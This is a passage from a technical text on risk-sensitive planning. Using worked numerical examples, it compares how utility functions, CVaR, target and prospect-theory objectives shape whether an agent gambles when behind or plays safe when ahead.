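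The utility function U(w) = −(30 − w)² is concave and rises until w reaches 30. Its absolute risk aversion is 1/(30 − w), which increases with wealth over that range. At a wealth of 5, an agent with this utility accepts the bet, because its expected utility is −601 with the bet and −625 without it. At a wealth of 20 it refuses, because the values are −106 with the bet and −100 without it. The logarithmic agent makes the opposite choice at both wealth levels.

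| Utility | A at wealth 5 | Choice at 5 | A at wealth 20 | Choice at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln w | 0.20 | refuse | 0.05 | accept |
| −exp(−0.1w) | 0.10 | refuse | 0.10 | refuse |
| −exp(−0.05w) | 0.05 | accept | 0.05 | accept |
| −(30 − w)² | 0.04 | accept | 0.10 | refuse |

All four utilities are concave over this range, so none of these agents is ever risk-seeking. The agent in the last row takes the bet when it has collected less reward and refuses it when it has collected more. It isn't gambling to recover losses, because the bet raises its expected total and it would never take one that lowered it.

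### Preferences that reverse at most once

The logarithmic agent's risk aversion falls steadily as it gets richer, so one might expect it to switch from a safer option to a riskier one and stay there. That holds when one of the options is certain, but not always when both are risky. Li (2022), in *One-switch Utility Functions and Applications*, works through an example with two gambles:

- Gamble A pays $10,000 with probability 0.2 and otherwise $1,000, for a mean of $2,800.
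- Gamble B pays $3,000 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses $2,000, for a mean of $2,500.

| Wealth | Expected log utility of A | Expected log utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 8.415 | 8.373 | A |
| $5,000 | 8.883 | 8.889 | B |
| $10,000 | 9.425 | 9.424 | A |

At $2,500, B's possible loss would take most of the agent's money. At $5,000, the agent can better afford that loss, and it prefers B for its more dependable payoff. At $10,000, the agent is less averse to risk, so it prefers A for its higher mean.

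Bell ruled out such double reversals in *One-Switch Utility Functions and a Measure of Risk* (1988). Under a *one-switch* utility, the agent either prefers the same one of two gambles at every level of wealth or changes its preference at a single critical level. As the example shows, falling risk aversion isn't enough to guarantee this. Li lists the four families of utility that Bell found to be one-switch: a quadratic, a linear function plus an exponential, a linear function times an exponential, and a sum of two exponentials.

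If utility is the sum of a line and an exponential, the agent's choice between two gambles can switch only once as its wealth grows. Li applies U(w) = 0.0003w − 8.48 exp(−w/2775) to the same two gambles. The linear part of expected utility is always 0.09 higher for A, because A's mean is $300 higher. The exponential part is higher for B, by 0.18 at a wealth of $2,500, and this difference shrinks steadily as wealth grows. The agent therefore chooses B until its wealth reaches about $4,400, and A from then on.

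According to *Strong one-switch utility* (2001), decision analysts like this family because, with suitable constants, it describes an agent that is risk-averse but becomes less so as its wealth grows. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) illustrates this pattern with a quiz-show contestant who doesn't know the answer to the million-dollar question. The contestant can leave with $500,000 or guess, with an even chance of $1,000,000 or $32,000. Guessing is worth $516,000 on average, so a contestant who is already very rich might guess, while one with little money takes the $500,000.

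The one-switch property limits how many times a preference can reverse, but it doesn't determine the direction of the reversal. For example, an agent with the quadratic utility function −(30 − w)² becomes more cautious as it gets richer.

Agents with one-switch utilities generally need to know their wealth, the running total of their reward. *Risk-Sensitive Planning with One-Switch Utility Functions* (Liu and Koenig, 2005) therefore adds wealth to the state. *An Exact Algorithm for Solving MDPs under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives* (Liu and Koenig, 2008) proves that as wealth falls towards minus infinity, some optimal policy depends only on the environment's state. This happens with Li's function, for example, because its exponential part outweighs its linear part at very low wealth, and past reward doesn't affect the best choice under an exponential utility alone.

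### Risk-seeking agents can go either way too

Most of the agents so far have been cautious. Koenig and Simmons give an example with a convex utility, U(c) = −√(−c), where c is the total reward and every reward is negative. The agent chooses between a certain −0.48 and an even chance of −0.10 or −1.00. The gamble's mean is −0.55, which is lower than the certain reward.

| Accumulated reward z | Utility of certain −0.48 | Expected utility of gamble | Better choice |
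|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.762 | −0.748 | gamble |
| −1.00 | −1.217 | −1.232 | certain −0.48 |

The agent gambles when its costs so far are low and takes the safe option when they are high. Koenig and Simmons explain that its utility curve is convex everywhere but flattens out as costs mount. With costs of 0.10 behind it, the agent would accept an average cost up to 0.09 higher than the safe option's to take this gamble, and the actual difference is only 0.07. With costs of 1.00, it would accept a difference of no more than 0.03. The agent is always risk-seeking, but less so as its costs grow, so it never takes bigger risks to win back its losses.

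The convex utility x² produces the opposite pattern. Given the earlier choice between a certain 5 points and an even chance of 9 or nothing, an agent with U(x) = x² gambles if it has collected fewer than 15.5 points and takes the certain 5 if it has more. Here A = −1/w, which rises towards zero as the agent collects more reward, so gains make it less risk-seeking.

A nonlinear utility therefore doesn't by itself make an agent gamble after doing badly. The x² agent, for example, never becomes risk-averse. With 20 points it turns down the even chance of 9, but it would still give up the certain 5 for an even chance of 9.9, which has a mean of only 4.95. For an agent to seek risk at low totals and avoid it at high ones, A has to change from negative to positive as the total rises. This requires a utility that is convex at first and then concave, such as an S-shaped curve.

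## Gambling when behind versus playing safe when ahead

An agent might gamble after bad luck and play safe after good luck for two reasons. It might be risk-seeking when it is behind, and take gambles that lower its expected reward in the hope of catching up. Or it might be so cautious when it is ahead that it turns down favourable gambles, and accept them only when it has less to protect. Agents that maximize CVaR are an example of this second kind. The two kinds can look identical from the outside, but you can tell them apart by comparing the gamble's mean reward with the safe option's.

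### CVaR as a shortfall below a threshold

The CVaR is the average total return over the fraction α of episodes with the lowest totals. The cutoff may fall within a group of episodes with equal totals. For example, if an agent gets 0 in one episode out of eight and 1.5 in all the others, the worst quarter is half zeros and half 1.5s, so the CVaR at α = 1/4 is 0.75.

(A common shorthand, which Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, also use, averages every total at or below the cut-off. That is the same thing if the totals vary continuously. Here it would include every episode and give 1.31.)

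Planning with this definition is awkward, because which episodes belong to the worst quarter depends on the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way to calculate the cut-off and optimize the CVaR at the same time, originally for investment portfolios. It uses the formula

CVaR = max over b of { b − (1/α) × E[max(b − X, 0)] },

where X is the total return and max(b − X, 0) is the *shortfall* below a threshold b. If X is above b, the shortfall is zero.

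Raising b slightly increases the first term by the same amount, but it also adds that amount to the shortfall of every episode already below b. Because the formula divides the average shortfall by α, raising b increases the result as long as fewer than a fraction α of episodes lie below b. The best b is therefore the cut-off for the worst fraction α of episodes. Subtracting those episodes' average distance below the cut-off from the cut-off itself leaves their average total.

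A planner can now choose b first and then look for the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below b, which is how Bäuerle and Ott solve the problem. With b fixed, the agent is simply maximizing expected utility, with

U(x) = −max(b − x, 0).

This U has slope 1 up to b and is flat after that, so it is concave and never decreases. The backward recursion on the augmented state applies as before. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the agent doesn't need to randomize.

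U can also be thought of as a cap, because minimizing the expected shortfall below b is the same as maximizing the expected total when points above b don't count. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes a training method that applies this cap directly, rewarding the agent for each point until its total reaches b and giving it nothing after that.

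### The two-step problem

In the two-step problem from Wang and colleagues, a coin flip pays 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses between a certain 0.5 and a 3/4 chance of 1.5. The next table shows how the three main plans get their scores for CVaR over the worst quarter of episodes:

| Plan | Totals and their probabilities | Worst quarter of episodes | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 0.5 (1/2), 1.5 (1/2) | all 0.5 | 0.5 |
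| Always gamble | 0 (1/8), 1 (1/8), 1.5 (3/8), 2.5 (3/8) | half 0, half 1 | 0.5 |
| Gamble after 0, play safe after 1 | 0 (1/8), 1.5 (7/8) | half 0, half 1.5 | 0.75 |

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers and gives 0.5 as the score of every policy that ignores the first reward. That is correct for always playing safe and always gambling, but mixing the two scores lower. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose between them, whatever its first reward was, scores 0.375.

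Under the third plan, the worst quarter ends among the episodes with a total of 1.5, so b = 1.5. The expected shortfalls below 1.5 are:

| First reward | Expected shortfall if safe | Expected shortfall if gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.375 | gamble |
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | safe |

After a 0, playing safe always leaves the agent with 0.5, which is 1 point short of 1.5. Gambling leaves it 1.5 points short a quarter of the time, for an average shortfall of 0.375. After a 1, playing safe brings the total to exactly 1.5, while gambling leaves the agent half a point short a quarter of the time, for an average shortfall of 0.125.

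The two possible first rewards are equally likely, so the best plan has an expected shortfall of (0.375 + 0)/2 = 0.1875. The formula then gives 1.5 − 4 × 0.1875 = 0.75, the same value we get by sorting the episodes.

A planner that doesn't know the right threshold has to search for it, and Wang and colleagues note that this search is not a convex problem, so it can have several peaks. Here, if the agent follows the best policy for each b, the quantity in the formula rises to 0.5 at b = 0.5, falls to 0.33 at b = 2/3, and rises again to 0.75 at b = 1.5. A search that starts near zero and only moves uphill would stop at the first peak, where the best policy is to always play safe. Wang and colleagues avoid this by checking a grid of thresholds.

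Repeating the calculation for other values of α shows that the agent should always play safe if α is below 3/16 and always gamble if it is above 11/16, so the first reward affects the best choice only between those values. An agent that considers only the very worst episodes should avoid the gamble even after a 0, while one that considers nearly all episodes has little reason to refuse it even after a 1.

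### Less cautious, but not risk-seeking

The gamble yields 1.125 on average, more than twice the certain 0.5, so an agent that cared only about expected reward would take it every time, whether or not it had started badly. The CVaR agent turns it down after a reward of 1 because reward above a total of 1.5 doesn't count. Only 0.5 of the 1.5 points from a successful gamble would count, which is no more than the certain option gives.

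The difference is clearer with a worse gamble. Suppose the gamble still pays 1.5, but with probability p, and b stays at 1.5. After a 0, the expected shortfall is 1.5 × (1 − p) for the gamble and 1 for the safe option, so the agent gambles if p is above 1/3, which is also when the gamble's mean exceeds the safe option's 0.5. After a 1, the agent plays safe for any p below 1. So the agent is no longer cautious after a 0, but it still won't accept a gamble with a lower mean than the safe option.

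After a 0, every possible total is at or below 1.5, where U is a straight line, so the agent is risk-neutral. After a 1, the possible totals lie on both sides of the bend in U, so the agent is risk-averse.

The earlier argument that an increasing, concave U never makes an agent risk-seeking also applies to this U, which is flat above b. At the last decision, a gamble that lowers the mean reward can never be better than the safe option. The argument uses Jensen's inequality, E[U(z + G)] ≤ U(z + E[G]), where G is the gamble's random reward. The inequality holds because some straight line touches the concave U at the average total, z + E[G], and is never below U. The line's average height over the gamble's outcomes is exactly U(z + E[G]), so the average of U can't be higher than that.

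The agent can still be indifferent between the two where U is flat. If it already has 1.5 points before the second choice, neither option can bring it below the threshold, so CVaR gives it no reason to prefer either. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) breaks such ties by expected value. In one example, the agent minimizes cost, and the lowest possible average cost over the worst tenth of episodes is 10. At one state, two of the three actions guarantee a total cost of no more than 10, so either preserves the optimal CVaR. The third sometimes leads to a cost of 20, so the method excludes it and picks whichever of the other two has the lower expected cost.

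With the same tie-break, an agent in the two-step problem would gamble again once it was far enough ahead. At a threshold of 1.5, it gambles with less than 5/6 of a point, plays safe with between 5/6 and 1.5, and gambles with 1.5 or more. (At 5/6, both options have an expected shortfall of 1/6.) The agent protects a lead that it could still lose, but has no reason for caution when even a failed gamble would leave it at or above the threshold.

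### Objectives that do reward catching up

Fairly small changes to the objective, such as maximizing the cut-off itself instead of the average below it, can produce real risk-seeking. Bäuerle and Ott give an example with costs, where one action costs 0 or 2 with equal probability and the other always costs 0.5. The average cost over the worst half of outcomes is 2 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, so an agent that minimizes this average chooses the second. The cut-off for the worst half, under their definition, is 0 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. An agent that minimizes the cut-off therefore chooses the first action, even though its mean cost of 1 is twice as high, because the agent ignores how large the costs beyond the cut-off are.

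The target objective is similar, since missing the target by a little is as bad as missing it by a lot. In the earlier example with a target of 3 points and one step left, an agent with 0 points chose a 1-in-4 chance of 3 points over a guaranteed 1 point. If it minimized its expected shortfall instead, it would take the guaranteed point, because that leaves it 2 points short, while the gamble leaves it 2.25 points short on average.

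Ávila Pires and colleagues also define an "optimistic" CVaR, the average return over a given fraction of episodes, taken from the best instead of the worst. They suggest it for problems such as discovering new algorithms, where an exceptional solution is very valuable and poor ones do no harm because people can throw them away. It also has a threshold form, but here the agent maximizes its expected *excess* above b, which makes U convex.

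Suppose b = 2, and the last choice is between a certain 0.5 points and a 1-in-4 chance of 1.5 points, which averages 0.375. If the agent has 1 point, it gambles, because the safe option would only bring it to 1.5, while the gamble has a 1-in-4 chance of bringing it to 2.5. If it already has 2 points, it plays safe, because the safe option adds 0.5 to its excess over b, while the gamble adds 0.375 on average.

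This agent will take a bad bet to catch up. Once it is above the threshold, it is risk-neutral rather than cautious, so it would accept any gamble with a higher mean than the safe option. By contrast, the ordinary CVaR agent is risk-neutral when it is far behind and cautious when it is ahead.

### How later choices can make a cautious agent gamble

The Jensen argument covers only the last decision. At earlier decisions, the agent still has later choices to make, so it compares totals by their continuation value, which is the highest expected utility it can still achieve from each total. This value need not be concave, even if U is concave.

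For any fixed sequence of later actions, the agent's expected utility is a concave function of its current total, because it is an average of shifted copies of U. The agent can choose its later actions after seeing its total, so its continuation value is the highest of several concave curves. Where two of these curves cross, the continuation value can bend upwards.

A calculation that extends Wang and colleagues' problem, and is not in their paper, shows the effect. Keep b = 1.5, and suppose the agent has 5/6 of a point before the second choice. Someone offers it a fair bet that would move it to 2/3 or to 1 with equal probability. The expected shortfalls are:

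| Total before the second choice | If safe | If gamble | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| 5/6 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

Without the bet, the smallest shortfall the agent can achieve is 0.167. With the bet, the expected shortfall is (0.208 + 0)/2 = 0.104, so the agent accepts it, even though the bet adds nothing to its average reward.

The bet helps only because the agent can choose afterwards. If the agent had to commit in advance to playing safe at the second choice, its average shortfall with the bet would be (0.333 + 0)/2 = 0.167, no better than before. Committing to the gamble would also give 0.167. With 5/6 of a point, neither option works particularly well for the agent. The bet moves it either to 1, where playing safe leaves no shortfall, or to 2/3, where gambling is clearly better.

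Since the fair bet is a strict improvement, the agent would also accept a slightly unfair one. Suppose the bet leaves it with 1 or 0.6, for an average of 0.8, which is less than the 0.833 it already has. The expected shortfall at 0.6 is 0.225, so the average shortfall with the bet is 0.1125, well below the 0.167 without it. The agent takes this mean-lowering bet because it is behind, and a safe 0.5 would bring it only to 1.33. By the definition used here, it is risk-seeking at that step, even though its U is concave.

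Jensen's inequality still holds for final totals, so the agent would never give up a guaranteed final total for a random one with a lower mean. Declining the unfair bet and then playing safe guarantees a final total of 1.33, while accepting it and then making the best choice gives 1.61 on average. The bet therefore lowers the expected reward at that step, but the plan that includes it has a higher expected total.

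With b fixed at 1.5, the agent takes the unfair bet, but an agent that starts an episode with 5/6 of a point and maximizes CVaR over the worst quarter from there would decline it and take the certain 1.33. The threshold of 1.5 has to come from a larger problem in which 5/6 is only one possible outcome. For example, suppose the first reward is 0 with probability 0.5, 5/6 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.4, and the agent is offered the unfair bet only after receiving 5/6. The best threshold is then 1.5. The highest possible CVaR is 0.683 without the bet, and accepting the bet whenever it is offered raises the CVaR to 0.705. An agent that maximizes CVaR over the whole episode would therefore accept the bet, even though it lowers its expected reward at that step.

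## Targets and break-even points

An agent with a target will take a gamble that lowers its expected reward if it is far enough behind, even at its last decision, unlike an agent that maximizes CVaR.

### Three steps to reach 3 points

Suppose an agent has three steps to collect at least 3 points. At each step, it chooses between a steady action, which adds 1 point with probability 0.9, and a long shot, which adds 3 points with probability 0.25. Either action adds nothing if it fails. The steady action adds 0.9 points on average and the long shot adds 0.75, so the long shot is a mean-lowering gamble.

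The backward recursion gives the probability of reaching the target after each action, assuming the agent makes the best choices from then on:

| Steps left | Accumulated reward z | Steady | Long shot | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.795 | 0.578 | steady |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | long shot |
| 2 | 1 | 0.835 | 0.4375 | steady |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | long shot |
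| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | long shot |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.25 | steady |
| 1 | 3 or more | 1 | 1 | either |

In the third row, the agent has 1 point and two steps left. The steady action brings it to 2 points nine times in ten, and from there its chance of success is 0.9. Otherwise it still has 1 point, and its chance of success is 0.25. Its overall chance of success is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.835.

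The agent repeats the steady action as long as it succeeds. If either of the first two steps fails, the agent can no longer reach 3 one point at a time, so it switches to the long shot and repeats that until it succeeds or runs out of steps. Three steady successes have a probability of 0.729. Switching after a failure at the second step adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0225, and switching after a failure at the first adds 0.1 × 0.4375 = 0.04375. The total probability of reaching 3 is about 0.795.

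A state-only policy has at most a 72.9% chance of reaching the target. Such a policy fixes in advance which steps will be long shots. If it includes any, the steady steps can add at most 2 points, so at least one long shot has to succeed for the agent to reach the target. Even with three long shots, the chance of that is only 57.8%, so the best plan has none. Choosing between plans at random doesn't help, because the overall chance is an average of the plans' chances and can't exceed the best one.

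The agent gives up very little reward for the higher chance of success. It collects 2.70 points on average if it always plays steady, and 2.66 if it follows the best policy for the target and returns to the steady action once it has 3 points.

With no points and two steps left, the agent would accept a long shot with any chance of success above zero. Even if the long shot succeeded only 1% of the time, and so averaged 0.03 points, the agent would choose it over the steady action, which averages 0.9. Yet at the start of the episode, the agent would turn down a long shot that succeeded 40% of the time, even though it would average 1.2 points, more than the steady action. Starting with the steady action would give the agent a 0.829 chance of reaching the target, compared with 0.784 if it started with the long shot.

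Once the agent has 3 points, its actions no longer affect the objective, because rewards in this problem are never negative. Its actions also have no effect when the target is out of reach. For example, an agent that needs 7 points and has none with two steps left can collect at most 6, so both actions have a value of zero. In either case, its behaviour depends on how its designer breaks ties or on whatever habits remain from training.

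### The break-even point in prospect theory

Prospect theory, discussed earlier for its probability weighting, also has a utility function, which is smoother than a target's but has a similar effect. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Lepel and Barakat give the commonly used version, which values a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent makes the curve concave for gains and convex for losses, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain.

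Suppose the reference point stays fixed at the agent's total at the start of the episode, and the agent maximizes expected utility without prospect theory's probability weighting. At its last decision, it is offered a bet with an even chance of winning or losing 100 points. The calculation uses two values, 100^0.88 = 57.54 and 200^0.88 = 105.90.

- **Even.** Declining is worth 0. Accepting is worth ½ × 57.54 − ½ × 2.25 × 57.54 = −35.97, so the agent declines.
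- **100 ahead.** Declining is worth 57.54. Accepting leaves the agent with 200 or 0, which is worth ½ × 105.90 = 52.95, so it declines.
- **100 behind.** Declining is worth −2.25 × 57.54 = −129.47. Accepting leaves it 200 behind or back at zero, which is worth −½ × 2.25 × 105.90 = −119.14, so it accepts.

When the agent is 100 points behind, it accepts somewhat worse than fair odds, taking the bet if the chance of winning is above 45.7%. At 46%, for example, the bet loses 8 points on average, so taking it is risk-seeking by the definition used here. Accepting a fair bet isn't, because a fair bet doesn't lower the mean.

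The agent requires a 54.3% chance of winning to take the bet when it is 100 ahead, and a 69.2% chance when it is even. It is most cautious at the break-even point because the bet there sets a possible gain against a possible loss, and the loss counts 2.25 times as much. When the agent is 100 behind, every possible result is a loss or zero, so the factor of 2.25 applies to all of them and cancels out.

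Being behind doesn't always make the agent accept a fair bet, either. At 50 behind, it declines the fair bet of 100 because half of the prize would go beyond break-even, where points are worth less to it. It starts accepting at about 66 behind and is most eager at exactly 100 behind, where a win would bring it back to even. At 1,000 behind, it is almost risk-neutral, requiring a 49.7% chance of winning, because the convex part of the curve is nearly straight that far down and winning 100 would not bring it much closer to break-even.

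### Bold play in unfavourable games

Mathematicians studied targets long before reinforcement learning existed. Shepp (2009) retells a problem from Dubins and Savage's book on gambling, in which a gambler must repay a debt or be killed by the mafia, and can raise the money only at a casino. According to *Optimal Gambling Systems*, Dubins and Savage began this work in 1956 and were the first to solve such problems systematically.

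In the simplest version, each bet pays even money and wins with probability p. The gambler can stake any amount they have and plays until they reach the target or go broke. If p is below ½, every bet loses money on average. Dubins and Savage proved that the best strategy in this case is *bold play*, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

A short calculation from formulas in Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains why. Each bet loses a fraction 1 − 2p of the stake on average, so the gambler's expected final fortune is

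starting fortune − (1 − 2p) × expected total of all stakes.

The final fortune is either zero or the target, so its expected value is the target multiplied by the probability of success. The gambler therefore maximizes that probability by staking as little money in total as possible, which means making a few large bets rather than many small ones.

Suppose p = 0.45 and the gambler has $50 but needs $100. Under bold play, they stake $50 once and succeed 45% of the time. If they bet $1 at a time, they stake about $500 in total before the game ends and lose nearly all of their $50 to the casino's edge. They reach $100 about once in 23,000 attempts.

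The bold gambler stakes $20 whether they have $20 or $80. Because this is all of their money in the first case and a quarter of it in the second, it looks like gambling when behind and caution when ahead. The available bets also change with the gambler's fortune, so the two cases don't compare the same options at different totals.

We also can't infer much from the size of the stake, because bold play is only one of infinitely many optimal strategies. With $40, the gambler can play boldly and stake all of it, or can stake $10 to try to reach $50 and then stake the whole $50. Siegrist proves that both strategies have the same chance of success.

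A limit on stakes can make bold play suboptimal. In an example adapted from *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018), the target is $100, no stake may exceed $30, and the gambler has $49. Bold play stakes $30. If the gambler loses, they have $19, and three wins in a row bring them only to $38, $68 and $98. If they stake $29 instead and lose, they have $20, and three wins bring them to $40, $70 and $100. When the chance of winning each bet, p, is low enough, avoiding the need for a fourth win is worth more than the extra dollar on the first bet. Schweinsberg proves that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, there is always some fortune at which bold play is not optimal, for any p below ½. Earlier work had shown that bold play remains optimal when the limit is exactly a third, a quarter or any smaller unit fraction of the target.

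### What a deadline adds

The advice reverses if the game favours the gambler (p above ½). Every bet then raises the expected fortune, and without a time limit the best strategy is to stake the minimum each time. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) gives the example of a gambler who has $100, wants $200 and wins each bet with probability 0.6. Betting $1 at a time makes success almost certain but takes 500 rounds on average. Bold play takes one round and succeeds 60% of the time. Staking roughly a tenth of the current fortune succeeds 99.99% of the time in about 45 rounds.

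With a deadline, Ekhad and Zeilberger calculate the best stake by backward recursion. For a gambler with i dollars and T rounds left, the probability of success is

f(i, T) = max over stakes x of [p f(i + x, T − 1) + (1 − p) f(i − x, T − 1)].

The method is the same as for the augmented state, with the gambler's money as z. Suppose the gambler has $2, needs $4 and again wins each round with probability 0.6. With three rounds left, the gambler should stake $1, which gives a success probability of 0.648, compared with 0.6 for staking $2. With two rounds left, the gambler should stake both dollars, because staking $1 would require two wins in a row, which has a probability of only 0.36.

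This gambler bets more as time runs out, but every bet in this game raises their expected fortune. In unfavourable games, a deadline often doesn't change the best strategy, because bold play already stakes as much as is useful. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) proves that bold play remains optimal with limited playing time if the gambler wins at most half of the bets and a win pays no more than even money.

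### Winning a timed game

A football team that wants to win must have more goals than its opponent when time runs out, so its target rises whenever the opponent scores. McMillen and Veloso (2007) studied this problem in *Thresholded Rewards* for teams of football-playing robots, which until then had followed hand-written rules about when to attack. The accumulated reward is the goal difference, and a threshold function turns the final difference into 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

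In their example, the team chooses one of three plays at every step:

| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Expected change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Offensive | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

A team that maximizes its expected goal difference always picks the balanced play. The offensive play is a gamble that lowers the expected goal difference substantially, since the team concedes twice as often as it scores. The defensive play lowers it slightly and makes a goal by either team less likely.

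With one step left, the expected values of the result are easy to work out:

| Score before the last step | Balanced | Offensive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal down | −0.95 | −0.75 | −0.99 |
| Level | 0 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| One goal up | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The best play is offensive when a team is a goal down, balanced when it is level and defensive when it is a goal up. So the team accepts a worse expected goal difference to take risks when it is behind and to avoid them when it is ahead. With more time left, it needs a larger deficit or lead before it abandons the balanced play.

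The goal difference changes by at most one per step, so once the lead or deficit is larger than the number of steps left, the result can no longer change. McMillen and Veloso's team then returns to balanced play by default.

Over 120 steps, always playing balanced wins 44.2% of games, loses 44.2% and ties 11.6%. The best policy wins about 50%, loses 35% and ties 15%.

McMillen and Veloso compute it by backward recursion on the augmented state, with the goal difference as the accumulated reward. If m is the largest possible change in score per step and h is the number of steps, the running time is at most proportional to

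|A| |S|² h² m.

|S| and |A| are again the numbers of states and actions. The square of h appears because a longer game has more steps and more possible scores at each step. The robot example has three original states but about 43,200 augmented ones.

McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random problems in which the opponent was always more likely to score than the team, whatever the team did. Maximizing expected goal difference gave an average result of −0.066, so the team lost more often than it won. The policies that took score and time into account averaged 0.197, so the team won more often than it lost despite being weaker at every step.

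Most of that advantage comes late in the game. On 60 of these problems, the best policies averaged 0.170. A simpler method that ignored the score for the first 40 steps and planned exactly for the last 80 averaged 0.161, with fewer than half as many augmented states.

All these results assume an opponent that never adapts, since the model treats the other team as part of the environment. A real opponent could change its own play after noticing that a losing team has started to attack, and McMillen and Veloso left that case for later work.

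The reward here is the goal difference, whereas in game programs that learned from wins and losses, the score is only part of the environment's state. The method also works without an opponent. In *Unknown Rewards in Finite-Horizon Domains*, McMillen and Veloso use a related approach to choose the difficulty of the words shown to web users, to maximize the chance of transcribing a document on time.

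### Investing towards a goal

*Reaching goals by a deadline* (Browne, 1999) studies an investor whose target is to have a certain sum by a certain date. It finds the investment policy that maximizes the probability of meeting that target, in a model where prices move continuously and the investor can trade at any moment.

The solution is connected to digital options, which pay a fixed sum if an asset ends above a certain price and nothing otherwise. Suppose the interest rate is zero and the investor has $50 but needs $100. They can spend everything on a digital option that costs $50 and pays $100. If nobody sells one, they can produce the same payoff by continually adjusting how much stock they hold. They end up with either $100 or nothing, much like the bold gambler.

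In the standard model of stock prices, the share of wealth that this investor holds in stock is

φ(d) / (u σ √τ).

Here u is current wealth as a fraction of the goal, σ is the stock's yearly volatility and τ is the number of years left. A standard normal variable falls below d with probability u, and φ(d) is the height of the bell curve at d. With a volatility of 20% and a year to go, an investor with 90% of the goal holds 98% of their wealth in stock. An investor with 50% of the goal borrows to hold stock worth four times their wealth, and one with 10% holds almost nine times their wealth. With three months left, all three proportions double.

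An investor who falls behind therefore takes much more risk in proportion to their wealth, and most people would consider it reckless. But the stock has a higher expected return than cash in this model, so holding more of it raises expected wealth, and the investor never takes a gamble that lowers it.

*Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends Browne's approach to investors with different degrees of risk aversion. It uses *lower partial moments*, which average the shortfall below the goal after raising it to a power k. With k = 0, any shortfall counts as 1, so minimizing the average maximizes the probability of reaching the goal. With k = 1, the average is the expected shortfall from the formula for CVaR.

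In the three-step problem, the choice of an agent with no points at the last step depends on k. With k = 1, it plays steady, because its expected shortfall is 2.1 that way and 2.25 with the long shot. With k = ½, it takes the long shot, because the average square root of the shortfall is 1.30 that way and 1.45 with steady play. The switch comes at about k = 0.80. For powers between 0 and 1, utility is convex below the target, as it is for losses in prospect theory, so an agent that cares somewhat about the size of a miss can still be risk-seeking when it is behind.

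### A floor under the worst case

A target agent ignores how badly it misses, so a designer might want to forbid the worst outcomes. Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees*, maximize the probability of reaching a target among policies whose total always stays above some floor L. In one of their examples, a traveller wants the best chance of reaching the airport three hours before a flight but must never arrive after check-in closes.

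One way to enforce a floor on the total reward is to set the utility U to minus infinity for any total at or below it. A policy with any chance of such a total then has an expected utility of minus infinity, so any policy that always stays above the floor is better. The best policy still depends on the past only through the accumulated reward. But the agent must now receive the whole utility at the end, because giving it in instalments would require taking the difference between two infinite utilities, which is undefined.

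The floor also makes planning faster. For each state and number of steps left, the planner first calculates the most the agent can be certain of collecting from there. If that amount plus the accumulated reward is L or less, the planner can discard the combination without examining it further.

A floor on the final total can change which agents gamble. Suppose an agent with one step left has a target of 3 points and must finish with a total above −1. It can take a guaranteed 1 point, or a gamble that adds 3 points with probability ¼ and otherwise subtracts 1.

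| Accumulated reward z | Total if the gamble fails | Best permitted choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 (forbidden) | safe |
| 1 | 0 | gamble |
| 2 | 1 | safe |

With the floor, the agent gambles only when it is behind and has enough points to absorb a loss. It no longer gambles at 0 points, so its risk-taking is no longer highest at the lowest totals.

Ermon and colleagues tested their method on the road network of San Joaquin County in California, which has 18,263 junctions, with randomly generated distributions of travel time. One test used a gradual deadline: a trip earned full credit if it took up to 3,100 units of time, less credit the longer it took beyond that, and none after 3,300. Every trip also had to take less than 3,843 units. The resulting policy was considerably more likely to meet the deadline than one that minimized average travel time. Every trip stayed within the limit, but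 a cluster of them took about 3,800 units, because once a trip had passed 3,300, shortening the rest of it earned no credit.

### Maximizing a quantile

A designer can also fix the probability of reaching the target and maximize the target, rather than the reverse. The τ-*quantile* of total return is the lowest value x such that the total is at most x with probability at least τ. The 0.5-quantile is the median. Bäuerle and Ott's agent that minimized the cut-off for its costs had this kind of objective.

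The highest τ-quantile an agent can achieve is the highest target it can reach with probability above 1 − τ. In the three-step problem, the best chances are 0.975 for a target of 2, 0.795 for 3, 0.416 for 4 and 0.256 for 5. So the best possible 0.1-quantile is 2, the best median is 3 and the best 0.7-quantile is 4. The choice of τ therefore determines which target the agent aims for. If the first step fails, an agent aiming for 2 points should keep playing steady, while one aiming for 3 should switch to the long shot.

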